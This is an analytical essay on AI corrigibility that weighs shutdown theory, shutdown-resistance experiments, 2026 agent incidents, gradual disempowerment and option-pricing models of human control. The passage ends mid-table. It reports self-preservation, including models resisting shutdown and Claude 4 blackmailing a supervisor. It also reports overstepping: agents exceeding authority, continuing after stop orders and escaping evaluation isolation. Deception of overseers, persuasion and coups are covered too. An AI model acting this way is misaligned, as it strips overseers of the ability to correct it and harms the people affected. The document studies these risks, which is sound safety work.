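If the score for shutting down is too low, the AI works to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the AI tries to get itself shut down, and might do something alarming to make that happen. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general. The AI has a reason to interfere unless shutting down and continuing to run score the same.

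Stuart Armstrong had proposed this kind of balance, known as utility indifference, five years earlier in a paper of the same name (Armstrong, 2010). He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that cared about the explosion would have a reason to take control of the detonator, which indifference would remove. Carey objected that indifference is brittle, because the AI might find some small use for the parts of the shutdown mechanism, and even a trivial benefit would tip the balance.

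Carey preferred a hard-coded override, in which one small, verified piece of software makes the AI stop on command, whatever it has calculated. In his game, this turns the person's expected loss into an expected gain of 0.9. The loss returns if the AI can avoid the situations in which the override applies. Obeying a command to stop also doesn't guarantee shutdown, so *Human Control* (2023) models the AI's decision to obey separately from shutdown itself, which includes shutting down any subordinate agents the AI has created.

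Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that the difficulty is widespread. Agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to stop the shutdown button being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. The conditions of the first theorem include consistent preferences and indifference to whether the agent has interfered with the button, if the results are the same. An agent that meets them and expects better results with the button unpressed will reliably try to keep it unpressed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a no-go result for agents that simply maximise expected reward, because such an agent earns nothing ever again once it switches off, while some states that people consider catastrophic still earn it a positive reward.

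Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such arguments establish as much as people think. His dog would rather eat what it picks up on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An AI might likewise prefer to continue its task, but prefer to stop once asked. Thorstad adds that arguments for existential risk need the stronger claim that AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, including any that involve human welfare, so an AI with such goals would have a reason to stop.

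The example of the dog is a fair reply to the claim that no agent with preferences of its own would obey. It is less helpful for Thornley's requirement that the agent not try to prevent the request, since a cleverer dog would avoid the command by eating the object before anyone noticed. An AI with a flawed idea of human welfare may also fail to recognise a catastrophe.

Two other proposals change the AI's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) favours AI systems that have no preference between some outcomes, even when one is slightly improved. If shutting down and carrying on were such a pair, the AI would have no reason to give anything up to make either more likely and, unlike an indifferent AI, would not come to prefer one because of a trivial benefit. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of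 being shut down, so that if it escaped control, it would switch itself off. The objection, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that such an AI may manipulate people into shutting it down. The proposal's defenders think this problem is not so serious.

All of these designs may reduce performance. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions impose a high "safety tax". Whether that tax is justified depends on how much real systems resist correction.

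### Shutdown tests on current models

Neth acknowledges that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Tests of these models are therefore more direct evidence about them than the theorems are.

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive test he found, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which each model requested one at a time. Partway through, the model learned that its next request would run a script that shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

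Instructions made a large difference. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Clarifying that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task still left Grok 4's resistance at 67 per cent. Telling it that the instruction took priority over any other lowered resistance to 2 per cent.

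Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers an explanation. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, put Gemini 2.5 Pro through the same kind of test and read its reasoning. The team concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. Resistance vanished when the team made clear that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad reports that it also vanished when the team told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

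Thorstad concludes that the tests by Schlatter's team are weak evidence that future AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The team studied a single task with nothing serious at stake, and the resistance that remained under clear instructions came largely from one of the thirteen models.

He is right about the catastrophe, but DeepMind's explanation is less reassuring than it may sound. Russell's remark about the coffee was also about finishing a job, and the theory never required a wish to survive. The explanation does suggest that developers can reduce this kind of resistance with little effort, by saying clearly which instruction comes first. But this only works if the model follows instructions once it understands them, and a model that has turned out badly may not.

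A drive to finish tasks explains some other results less well. In an experiment that Thorstad also describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him into cancelling the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, who gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to preserve the other model, in some cases by deceiving the people in charge. A drive to finish the task can't explain this, because finishing it would have led to the shutdown. Both scenarios were artificial, and the finding that all seven models acted this way doesn't measure how often they would do so at work.

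More realistic tests have begun to appear. *ShutdownMod* (2026), published in October, turns ordinary agent tasks, including programming benchmarks and logs of real developers' work, into shutdown tests. It covers seven recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Using varied, realistic tasks answers part of Thorstad's complaint about relying on a single task, and should make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. In some runs, the model has no procedure for verifying a shutdown request, and in some of these the request appears in the material the model is working on. Disobedience could be the right response in these runs, because an AI that stopped for anyone who asked would let unauthorised people correct it.

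### How quickly people noticed in 2026

Outside shutdown tests, AI agents in 2026 often did more than people had authorised. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. Across thousands of test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them 19.2 per cent of the time. By May, the evaluation organisation METR had collected as many as 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*.

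In February, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an AI agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting them. She noticed at once and used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. Yue had the right and the will to stop the agent, but she also needed physical access to the machine, which was in her own home or office. She would not have had that access to a system spread across many data centres.

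In March, an in-house agent at Meta posted technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee using it. The advice was wrong, and another employee followed it. Engineers then had access for almost two hours to sensitive company and user data they weren't authorized to see, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. A working off switch would not have helped much, because by then the harm depended on a person's actions.

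Other incidents happened during AI companies' own evaluations. According to Mint, OpenAI disclosed in July that during an evaluation, its models got past measures meant to isolate them from the internet and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said it was responding with stronger isolation, tighter controls on access to its models and more monitoring.

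Anthropic took much longer, about eight months, to find one of its own cases, even though it employs people to look for them. It disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Mint reports that a review in September found a further incident from January.

A delay that long can mean an AI is no longer worth stopping. In the earlier example, a bad AI did 200 of damage and cancelling it cost 50. Suppose the damage comes at 5 a week. If people notice after one week, cancelling the AI still prevents 195 of damage at a cost of 50. After 35 weeks, or about eight months, it prevents only 25, which is less than it costs. An AI with bad aims might go on doing harm for that long, unlike an isolated break-in.

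Stopping an agent also doesn't retract what it has already sent. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents on 9 October, in which its agents sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form after being told not to.

In the cases where the accounts describe the response, people regained control once they knew what was happening and could reach the system. This is mildly encouraging about the survival probability, though none of these agents seems to have been determined to prevent correction. Slow detection is more worrying, and the known delays probably understate the problem, because incidents that nobody has noticed don't appear in METR's database or in companies' disclosures.

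## Can people lose the ability to correct AI without anyone taking it away?

Even if an AI obeys every order to stop, somebody still has to give the order. The people in charge may not notice that anything is wrong. They may have forgotten how to do the work themselves, or they may depend on the system so heavily that switching it off would do more harm than its faults do. The decision may have passed to people who gain from leaving it on. In each case the off switch still works, and humans may still be in control under the law.

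### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues described this kind of loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In earlier accounts of AI catastrophe, AI systems mostly seized control suddenly. Here, people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation.
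2. AI systems will become better than human experts at more and more of this work, so organisations will replace people with them.
3. An institution that needs people less has less reason to serve them.
4. Losing influence in one area weakens people in the others. A state that doesn't need its citizens' labour can ignore them more easily, and AI's influence over culture may make it harder for them to organise.
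5. So people could permanently lose influence over their institutions, even if every AI system does what its designers intended.

Kulveit and colleagues thought that this could plausibly lead to human extinction, and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The third premise is only partly true. Many states spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work. But pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so the example doesn't show how a state would treat a population it never expected to need again. The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Without it, people who lost their jobs to AI could still use their votes to get a share of what AI produced, and the loss would not be permanent.

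### Counting who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux offer a way to measure such a loss. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

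When a committee of five people decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, and there are ten such groups of three. If an AI system replaces one member, only four all-human groups of three remain. A second replacement leaves one, and a third leaves none, so the two remaining people can't decide anything without an AI's vote. No single replacement looks like a handover, although the first removes more of the all-human groups than the other two combined.

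Moon and Boudreaux identify three mechanisms. The committee illustrates two of them, human disenfranchisement (fewer people in decision-making roles) and AI enfranchisement (AI systems joining the groups that decide). The third is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the alternatives that reach people. A committee of five people might appear to be fully in charge while choosing among three repairs that an AI had shortlisted, without knowing that it had left shutdown off the list.

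In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gave three reasons why people might never leave this state. The AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, people might have lost the skills to take it back, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

The model describes what a loss of agency would consist of, but it doesn't show that one is under way. To detect one, Boudreaux suggests watching trends such as how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. A drop in the override rate is ambiguous, because the rate falls both when the AI improves and when people stop checking. An organisation could tell the two causes apart by planting known errors in the recommendations and counting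 how many its staff catch.

### Not seeing that correction is needed

Overseers who can see every option may still choose badly if an AI argues for leaving things as they are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI persuades people in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

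Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, ordinary people shifted other people's opinions by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 12.9. The debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have said in their place. In another experiment, AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional canvassers persuaded them to give about 7 pence more.

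The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and his co-authors limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

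This is a problem for oversight even if the AI has no aims of its own, because a company could use an AI to argue that its product doesn't need to be withdrawn. Limiting how much an AI can submit to its overseers, and giving them time to check each claim, might remove much of the AI's advantage.

But these experiments tested online survey participants discussing policy, and an engineer auditing a system may be harder to sway. The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This would be less reassuring for a board that votes on a shutdown an hour after reading the AI's case, or for overseers who talk to the system every day.

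### Losing the skill

People can also notice a fault but be unable to manage without the system. Researchers can measure this in colonoscopy, because doctors can examine some patients with AI and others without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after.

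The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused it, however. The patients before and after differed in several ways, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought the statistical adjustments had probably not removed all the confounding. She also noted that the study didn't report withdrawal time, roughly how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted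 that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

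| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. But some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. If a hospital has to switch off a faulty system overnight, its staff will still be used to the AI's help, as the Polish doctors were. If it can withdraw the system slowly, its staff may recover their skills. A temporary loss of skill therefore makes the option to correct AI harder to use, but the option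 remains if patients can wait.

The doctors in both studies already knew how to work without AI. People who have always worked with it would have no earlier skill to recover. Finding polyps is also a different task from diagnosing faults in an AI system, so these results are better evidence of whether people can manage without AI than of whether they can repair it.

### A price that rises every year

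Suppose an AI system has a fault, and switching it off in any given year would prevent an expected 100 units of harm. In the first year, switching it off would lose services worth 30 units. This loss grows by a quarter each year, as the people who used to do the work leave and other firms build their products around the system, so in year *t* it is 30 × 1.25^(*t* − 1).

| Year | Cost of switching off | Expected harm avoided | Net gain from switching off |
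|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 100 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 100 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 46.9 | 100 | 53.1 |
| 4 | 58.6 | 100 | 41.4 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 100 | 26.8 |
| 6 | 91.6 | 100 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 114.4 | 100 | −14.4 |

In the seventh year, people depend on the system so much that leaving it on becomes a better choice than switching it off. The fault is no less harmful than before, the owner still has every right to switch the system off, and a shutdown drill would go perfectly. Leaving it on is still the better choice even if the decisions that made people so dependent were mistakes.

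Doubling the harm to 200 keeps the option worth using only until the tenth year, because dependence compounds while the harm stays the same. If the harm stayed at 100 but dependence grew by 10 per cent a year instead of 25, the option would remain worth using until the fourteenth. In this example, slowing the growth of dependence keeps the option worth using for longer than doubling the harm does.

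The real cost of withdrawing an AI system does not necessarily keep rising. It may level off once the system has taken on all the work it is suited to, and it may fall if somebody develops a substitute. But firms that build on the system have little reason to consider how much harder each of them makes it to withdraw. A bank that connects its payments to the system pays for the connection, but everyone who might later want the system off shares the added cost of withdrawing it.

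### When the people in charge prefer to leave it on

The table counts harm to everyone. Suppose the system's owner bears only half the harm but the whole cost of switching off. The owner will then weigh that cost against a harm of 50, and switching off will stop being worthwhile for the owner in the fourth year, three years before it stops being worthwhile for society as a whole. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because the owner has the authority to correct the system but suffers only part of the damage.

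The gap could widen if control of AI becomes more concentrated. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes leading AI research as controlled by a few large corporations, with support from banks, investors and government agencies. Hackenburg and his co-authors write that persuasive AI could give its suppliers considerable power, because they decide which positions their models argue for. But they also say that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

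Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a more extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. This is a deliberate act rather than a drift of authority, but the AI systems involved need not resist anyone. Forethought argues that replacing people with AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective after a coup, and that the new rulers could even replace their own supporters. The rulers might retain excellent control over their AI systems and use it to keep those systems loyal to themselves.

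That would also fit the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, because a handful of people can form the one decisive coalition. So the option to correct AI protects a society only if the people who hold it would use it for that society's benefit. None of these sources measures how likely authority is to pass to people who wouldn't.

### Would people push back?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, offers the guess that catastrophes of this kind are a tenth as likely as ones caused by misaligned AI or by an extreme concentration of power. It also questions why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged, and argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent.

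The point about aligned AI is compatible with the option argument, which supports keeping control only until people know whether an AI is good. But people who drift into dependence give up the chance to check before they know, so if they end up with a good AI, it will be by luck.

Whether people can deal with problems as they emerge depends on how soon they notice them and how long they take to act. In the worked example, a response that takes three years to organise works if people notice the fault in the second year, but comes too late if they notice it in the fifth. Some critics expect honest AI advisers to warn citizens in time to vote for a change of course. Defenders of the argument reply that governments have done too little about climate change despite clear scientific warnings.

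Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account includes only feedback loops that make things worse and leaves out opposition, in which people who see a threat organise against it. People also respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers who think a bank is failing rush to withdraw their money, so a backlash against AI could begin well before the worst harms arrive. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

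Jedlička is right that it would be unusual for people to steadily lose the ability to correct AI without any resistance. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and a movement to switch off an AI system would have to persuade others to give up its services. The movement would have the best chance while people would lose little by switching the system off, but there would also be the least visible harm to organise around at that stage.

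Societies have nonetheless given up entrenched technologies. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams around the world when scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and later amendments turned its limits into a near-total phase-out.

Phasing out CFCs was easier than withdrawing a general-purpose AI might be, for several reasons. Scientists could measure ozone with instruments that CFCs did not affect. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, and some of them could profit from selling the replacements. People kept their refrigerators, so exercising the option meant paying to switch chemicals rather than giving up refrigeration. Richer countries helped poorer ones pay, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave governments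 a reason to join.

Much of this could apply to an AI that does one job. If a hospital's polyp detector turns out to be faulty, the hospital can buy another, and examine patients without one in the meantime. This applies less well if every available model has the same fault, because the only safe substitute may then be people. Keeping enough of them in practice to take over would cost money every year, even though they wouldn't be needed in most years.

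## How much is the option worth if it may vanish before it is needed?

In the running example, people who keep control gain 40 compared with people who hand over at once, because they avoid a 0.2 chance of losing 200. That assumed they could always cancel a bad AI. If nobody can stop it, a bad AI does the same 200 of damage it would have done after a handover, so the gain has to be multiplied by the survival probability, *s*:

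gain from keeping control = 0.2 × *s* × 200 = 40*s*

With the earlier illustrative figure of 0.66 for *s*, the gain is about 26.

If control costs 10 whatever happens, people should pay for it only if *s* is above 0.25. The threshold rises to about 0.42 if a bad AI does 30 of damage before anyone cancels it and cancelling it loses 50 in services, because the gain is then 24*s*. Both thresholds are below 0.5, so an option can be worth its cost even if it fails more often than it works.

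### Why the average failure rate misleads

People in this example never cancel a good AI, so they lose nothing if the off switch would have failed on one. The option's value therefore depends on how the failures are split between good and bad AIs.

Suppose correction would fail in 10 per cent of all cases. If the failures are random, correction fails for one bad AI in ten, so *s* is 0.9 and the gain is 36. If all the failures are among bad AIs, which make up 20 per cent of cases, correction fails for half of them, so *s* is 0.5 and the gain is 20.

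| Failure rate across all cases | *s* if failures are random | Gain | *s* if all failures are in the bad case | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 38 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 36 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, people can correct four AIs out of five, but the option is worth nothing because the fifth is the only one they would want to stop.

Failures probably cluster in the bad case, since an AI with bad aims may resist correction or hide the need for it, while a good one would help. If a fifth of a developer's systems were bad and it could correct 90 per cent of all its systems, it would therefore know only that *s* was between 0.5 and 1.

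### Options whose seller may not pay

Investors face a similar problem when they buy an option privately instead of on an exchange, because no clearing house guarantees payment. Johnson and Stulz published an early and influential model of these "vulnerable" options in 1987. According to *Pricing the Vulnerable American Options* (Yang and Duan, 2006), the seller in that model has no other debts and defaults if the option becomes worth more than the seller's assets, which then go to the buyer.

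Suppose an investor buys an option to sell one share in a company for $50, and the option seller's only asset is another share in the same company.

| Share price | What the seller owes | What the seller has | What the investor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $10 | $40 | $10 |
| $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| $10 | $40 | $10 | $10 |
| $0 | $50 | $0 | $0 |

The investor's protection grows until the share falls to $25. After that it shrinks, and it disappears if the company becomes worthless.

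Correction of AI could fail in the same way, working against small faults but not against the worst ones. Suppose two kinds of bad AI are equally likely, one doing 40 of damage and the other 360, so the average is still 200. If people can always stop the milder kind and never the more dangerous kind, *s* is 0.5, but the gain from control is only 0.1 × 40 = 4 instead of 20. So *s* should weight each bad case by the damage at stake.

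Yang and Duan also report that the finance researcher Peter Klein objected in 1996 that few traders take positions large enough for a single option to bankrupt the seller. Sellers usually have other debts. Klein and Inglis later combined the two approaches. In their version, the level of assets at which a seller defaults has a fixed part, for its other debts, and a part that varies with what it owes on the option. The ability to correct an AI is plausibly vulnerable to both kinds of problem. A power cut or a shortage of engineers could prevent people from correcting any system, good or bad, whereas resistance from the system would be a problem mainly if the system is bad.

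*CVA and vulnerable options in stochastic volatility models* (Alos, Antonelli and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the seller's default is independent of the option's payoff, the option is worth its default-free price multiplied by a factor for the seller's survival. In the running example, that is 40 × 0.9 = 36. If default and payoff are correlated, the price needs a correction. When all the failures happen in the bad case, the correction is −16, which reduces the gain to 20.

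Alos and her co-authors give the example of an investor who buys from one bank a call option on the shares of a competing bank. If the first bank gets into trouble, its customers may move to the competitor, and the competitor's shares may rise. The option then becomes valuable just as the bank that sold it is least able to pay.

Bankers call this wrong-way risk. The trade publication Risk.net explains in *Wrong way risk* that banks ordinarily model a counterparty's creditworthiness separately from the amount it owes them, which ignores a significant source of loss when the two are correlated. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) calls wrong-way risk specific when the correlation comes from the nature of the transactions with that counterparty. The risk that a bad AI prevents its own correction is specific in this sense, because the same aims that make correction necessary give the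 AI a reason to resist it.

Buyers of vulnerable options often recover part of what they are owed, and a failed correction might also do some good, for example if engineers shut down most copies of a system but not all. If failed corrections still prevent 40 per cent of the damage, then with *s* at 0.5 the gain is 40 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 28 instead of 20.

Default risk can also reverse the usual rule that a longer life makes an option more valuable. *A Multidimensional Exponential Utility Indifference Pricing Model with Applications to Counterparty Risk* (2011) prices a put option whose seller may default, and finds that, for the parameters it considers, a longer life lowers the option's value. More time gives the share price more chance to fall, which helps the buyer, but it also gives the seller more chance to default, and here the second effect is larger. Similarly, a long trial of an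 AI gives people more time to learn about it, but they could also lose the ability to act on what they learn during that time.

### Adding the hazard rate to the discount rate

A single survival probability is enough if there is one moment when people find out whether the AI is bad. In practice, they have to decide repeatedly whether to act now or wait, and they could lose the option at any point. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance per year of losing the option, given that it has lasted so far.

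If *h* is constant, the chance that the option survives for *t* years is e^(−*ht*). Discounting at an interest rate *r* already multiplies a benefit *t* years away by e^(−*rt*). A benefit that people can get only if the option is still there is therefore worth today:

benefit × e^(−*rt*) × e^(−*ht*) = benefit × e^(−(*r* + *h*)*t*)

The hazard rate adds to the discount rate. At 4 per cent interest, a benefit of 100 in ten years is worth 67 today. If there is also an 8 per cent hazard a year of losing the option, the benefit is worth 30 today.

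*Evaluating the occurrence and disappearance of real options* (Nishihara, 2010) shows that this still holds when the holder can choose the best moment to act. In Nishihara's model, a firm can invest in a project whose value changes unpredictably, but the opportunity may vanish because of a new regulation, a rival, a political change or a natural disaster. Nishihara credits Weeds with showing in 2002 that such a firm should behave like one with a permanent opportunity and a higher discount rate. The more likely the opportunity is to vanish, the less the firm gains by waiting. In the extreme case, it should invest as soon as the project is worth more than it costs.

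### When to use an option that may vanish

The size of the effect depends on the parameter values. Let *V* be the value of a project, *I* the cost of investing in it, and *W* its salvage value, or what the owner gets for abandoning it. Each year the project pays its owner a share δ of its value, and σ is the volatility of that value.

1. Let *F* be the value of the option while its holder waits. On average, changes in *V* must give the holder the interest rate *r* on *F*, and also make up for the hazard *h* of losing all of *F*:

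   ½σ²*V*²*F*″ + (*r* − δ)*VF*′ − (*r* + *h*)*F* = 0

2. A function of the form *F* = *AV*^β, where *A* is a constant, satisfies this equation if β solves the quadratic

   ½σ²β(β − 1) + (*r* − δ)β − (*r* + *h*) = 0

3. The quadratic has one root above 1 and one below 0. An option to invest becomes worthless as *V* falls towards zero, so it takes the positive root. An option to abandon becomes worthless as *V* grows very large, so it takes the negative root.

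4. At the trigger, *V*\*, the holder is just willing to act. For investing, the option must then be worth exactly *V*\* − *I*, and its slope must be 1. For abandoning, it must be worth *W* − *V*\*, with a slope of −1. Solving each pair of conditions gives

   *V*\* = β/(β − 1) × *I* for investing, and *V*\* = β/(β − 1) × *W* for abandoning

In a paper they call very preliminary, *Finite project life and (in)finite options duration*, Balter, Huisman and Kort (2019) use the same quadratic for an investment option that may disappear.

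Suppose the interest and payout rates are both 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent. The middle term of the quadratic is then zero, which leaves β(β − 1) = 2 + 50*h*. With no hazard the right-hand side is 2, so the roots are 2 and −1. The right-hand side rises to 6 at a hazard of 8 per cent and to 12 at 20 per cent. The table sets *I* and *W* at 100.

| Hazard rate | Roots | Invest when the project's value rises to | Abandon when its value falls to | Value of either option when the project is worth 100 | Value if the holder ignores the hazard |
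|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and −1 | 200 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 8% | 3 and −2 | 150 | 67 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 4 and −3 | 133 | 75 | 10.5 | 6.3 |

The last column shows what the option is worth to a holder who acts as though it will last for ever, waiting for 200 before investing or 50 before abandoning. At a hazard of 20 per cent, this mistake reduces the option's remaining value by about 40 per cent.

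For advanced AI, the risk of losing an option favors deploying sooner before deployment and switching the AI off sooner afterward. Before deployment, people hold the option to wait. If they can always deploy later, they should wait until the system is worth twice what it costs. If they could lose the chance to deploy, they should deploy sooner, at a smaller margin. Once the AI is running, they hold the option to correct it. If that option is permanent, they can wait until the AI's apparent value falls to half of what they would recover by switching it off. If the option may vanish, they should switch the AI off sooner, when the case against it is weaker.

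A company could therefore use the same theory to argue for launching early as a regulator uses to argue for stopping early, and both could be right. But they would need separate estimates of the hazard, because a high chance of losing the opportunity to deploy doesn't imply a high chance of losing the ability to correct.

The hazard never justifies acting on the slightest doubt. Even at a hazard of 20 per cent, the holder in the table waits until the project's value has dropped by a quarter. Klein's later research on options that the buyer can use at any time similarly found that doubts about the seller don't always make it best to exercise early, according to SFU Beedie's *The effect of counterparty credit risk on American options*.

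Balter and her co-authors also find that a firm whose opportunity may vanish invests earlier but builds less capacity. If instead the project may end after the firm has invested, the firm waits longer because it expects fewer years of income. When the same risk threatens both the opportunity and the finished project, the firm could invest earlier or later than it would without that risk.

### How much evidence is enough?

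The triggers are in units of value, but people overseeing an AI are more likely to ask how sure they need to be that it is bad. The running example can answer this. Suppose the AI is already operating and people think it is bad with probability *p*. They can cancel it now, for a result of 0, or wait a year and find out for certain. If the AI is good, waiting brings the full 100. If it is bad, they cancel it then, provided that correction still works, and otherwise lose 200. Waiting is worth:

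100 × (1 − *p*) − 200 × *p* × (1 − *s*)

They should cancel now if this is negative, which happens when *p* is above 1/(3 − 2*s*).

| Chance that correction still works in a year if the AI is bad | Cancel now if the chance of a bad AI is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | never |
| 0.9 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 38% |
| 0 | 33% |

If the option is perfectly secure, people should wait to learn whether the AI is good or bad, however worrying the signs are, because in this example they lose nothing by waiting a year. If the option has a 0.5 probability of surviving, they should act as soon as a bad AI is more likely than a good one. If they expect to lose the option within the year, they should decide as though this were their last chance.

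Acting on weaker evidence means cancelling more good AIs. At a threshold of 50 per cent, about half of the systems that only just reach it would have turned out well. Cancelling them loses their benefits, but people may be able to reduce this loss. The example assumes that cancellation is permanent, whereas an operator can often suspend a system, investigate, and restart it. If a suspension sacrifices little and doesn't make later correction harder, people can justify it on much weaker evidence than they would need to scrap the system.

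### When nobody knows the date

If the hazard rate is constant, an option that has survived for ten years is as likely to vanish in the next year as one that has survived for a day. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it means that people learn nothing about the danger from the option's survival.

Suppose instead that overseers think their option to correct is equally likely to be robust, with a hazard of 2 per cent a year, or fragile, with a hazard of 38 per cent. Their average estimate is then 20 per cent. If the option is still there after five years, it is probably robust, and their estimate should drop to about 7 per cent. But they can lower their estimate only if they know the option has survived. If they never test it, they could have lost it years ago. The hazard may also rise as AI systems become more capable.

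Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda, in *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, studied how uncertainty about when an event will happen affects the decision to act. In their model, a firm with a finished product chooses when to launch it. Profits in the market grow steadily until some unknown date and then decline, perhaps because a substitute appears. The firm can't recover the cost of launching, so the worst outcome is to launch just before the decline begins.

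Textbook theory predicts that greater risk makes a firm wait longer and makes its option to wait more valuable. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda found that neither has to be true when the risk is about timing. They kept the average date of the downturn at 2 and made the actual date more uncertain:

| Variance of the date | When the firm plans to launch | Value of the opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 560 |
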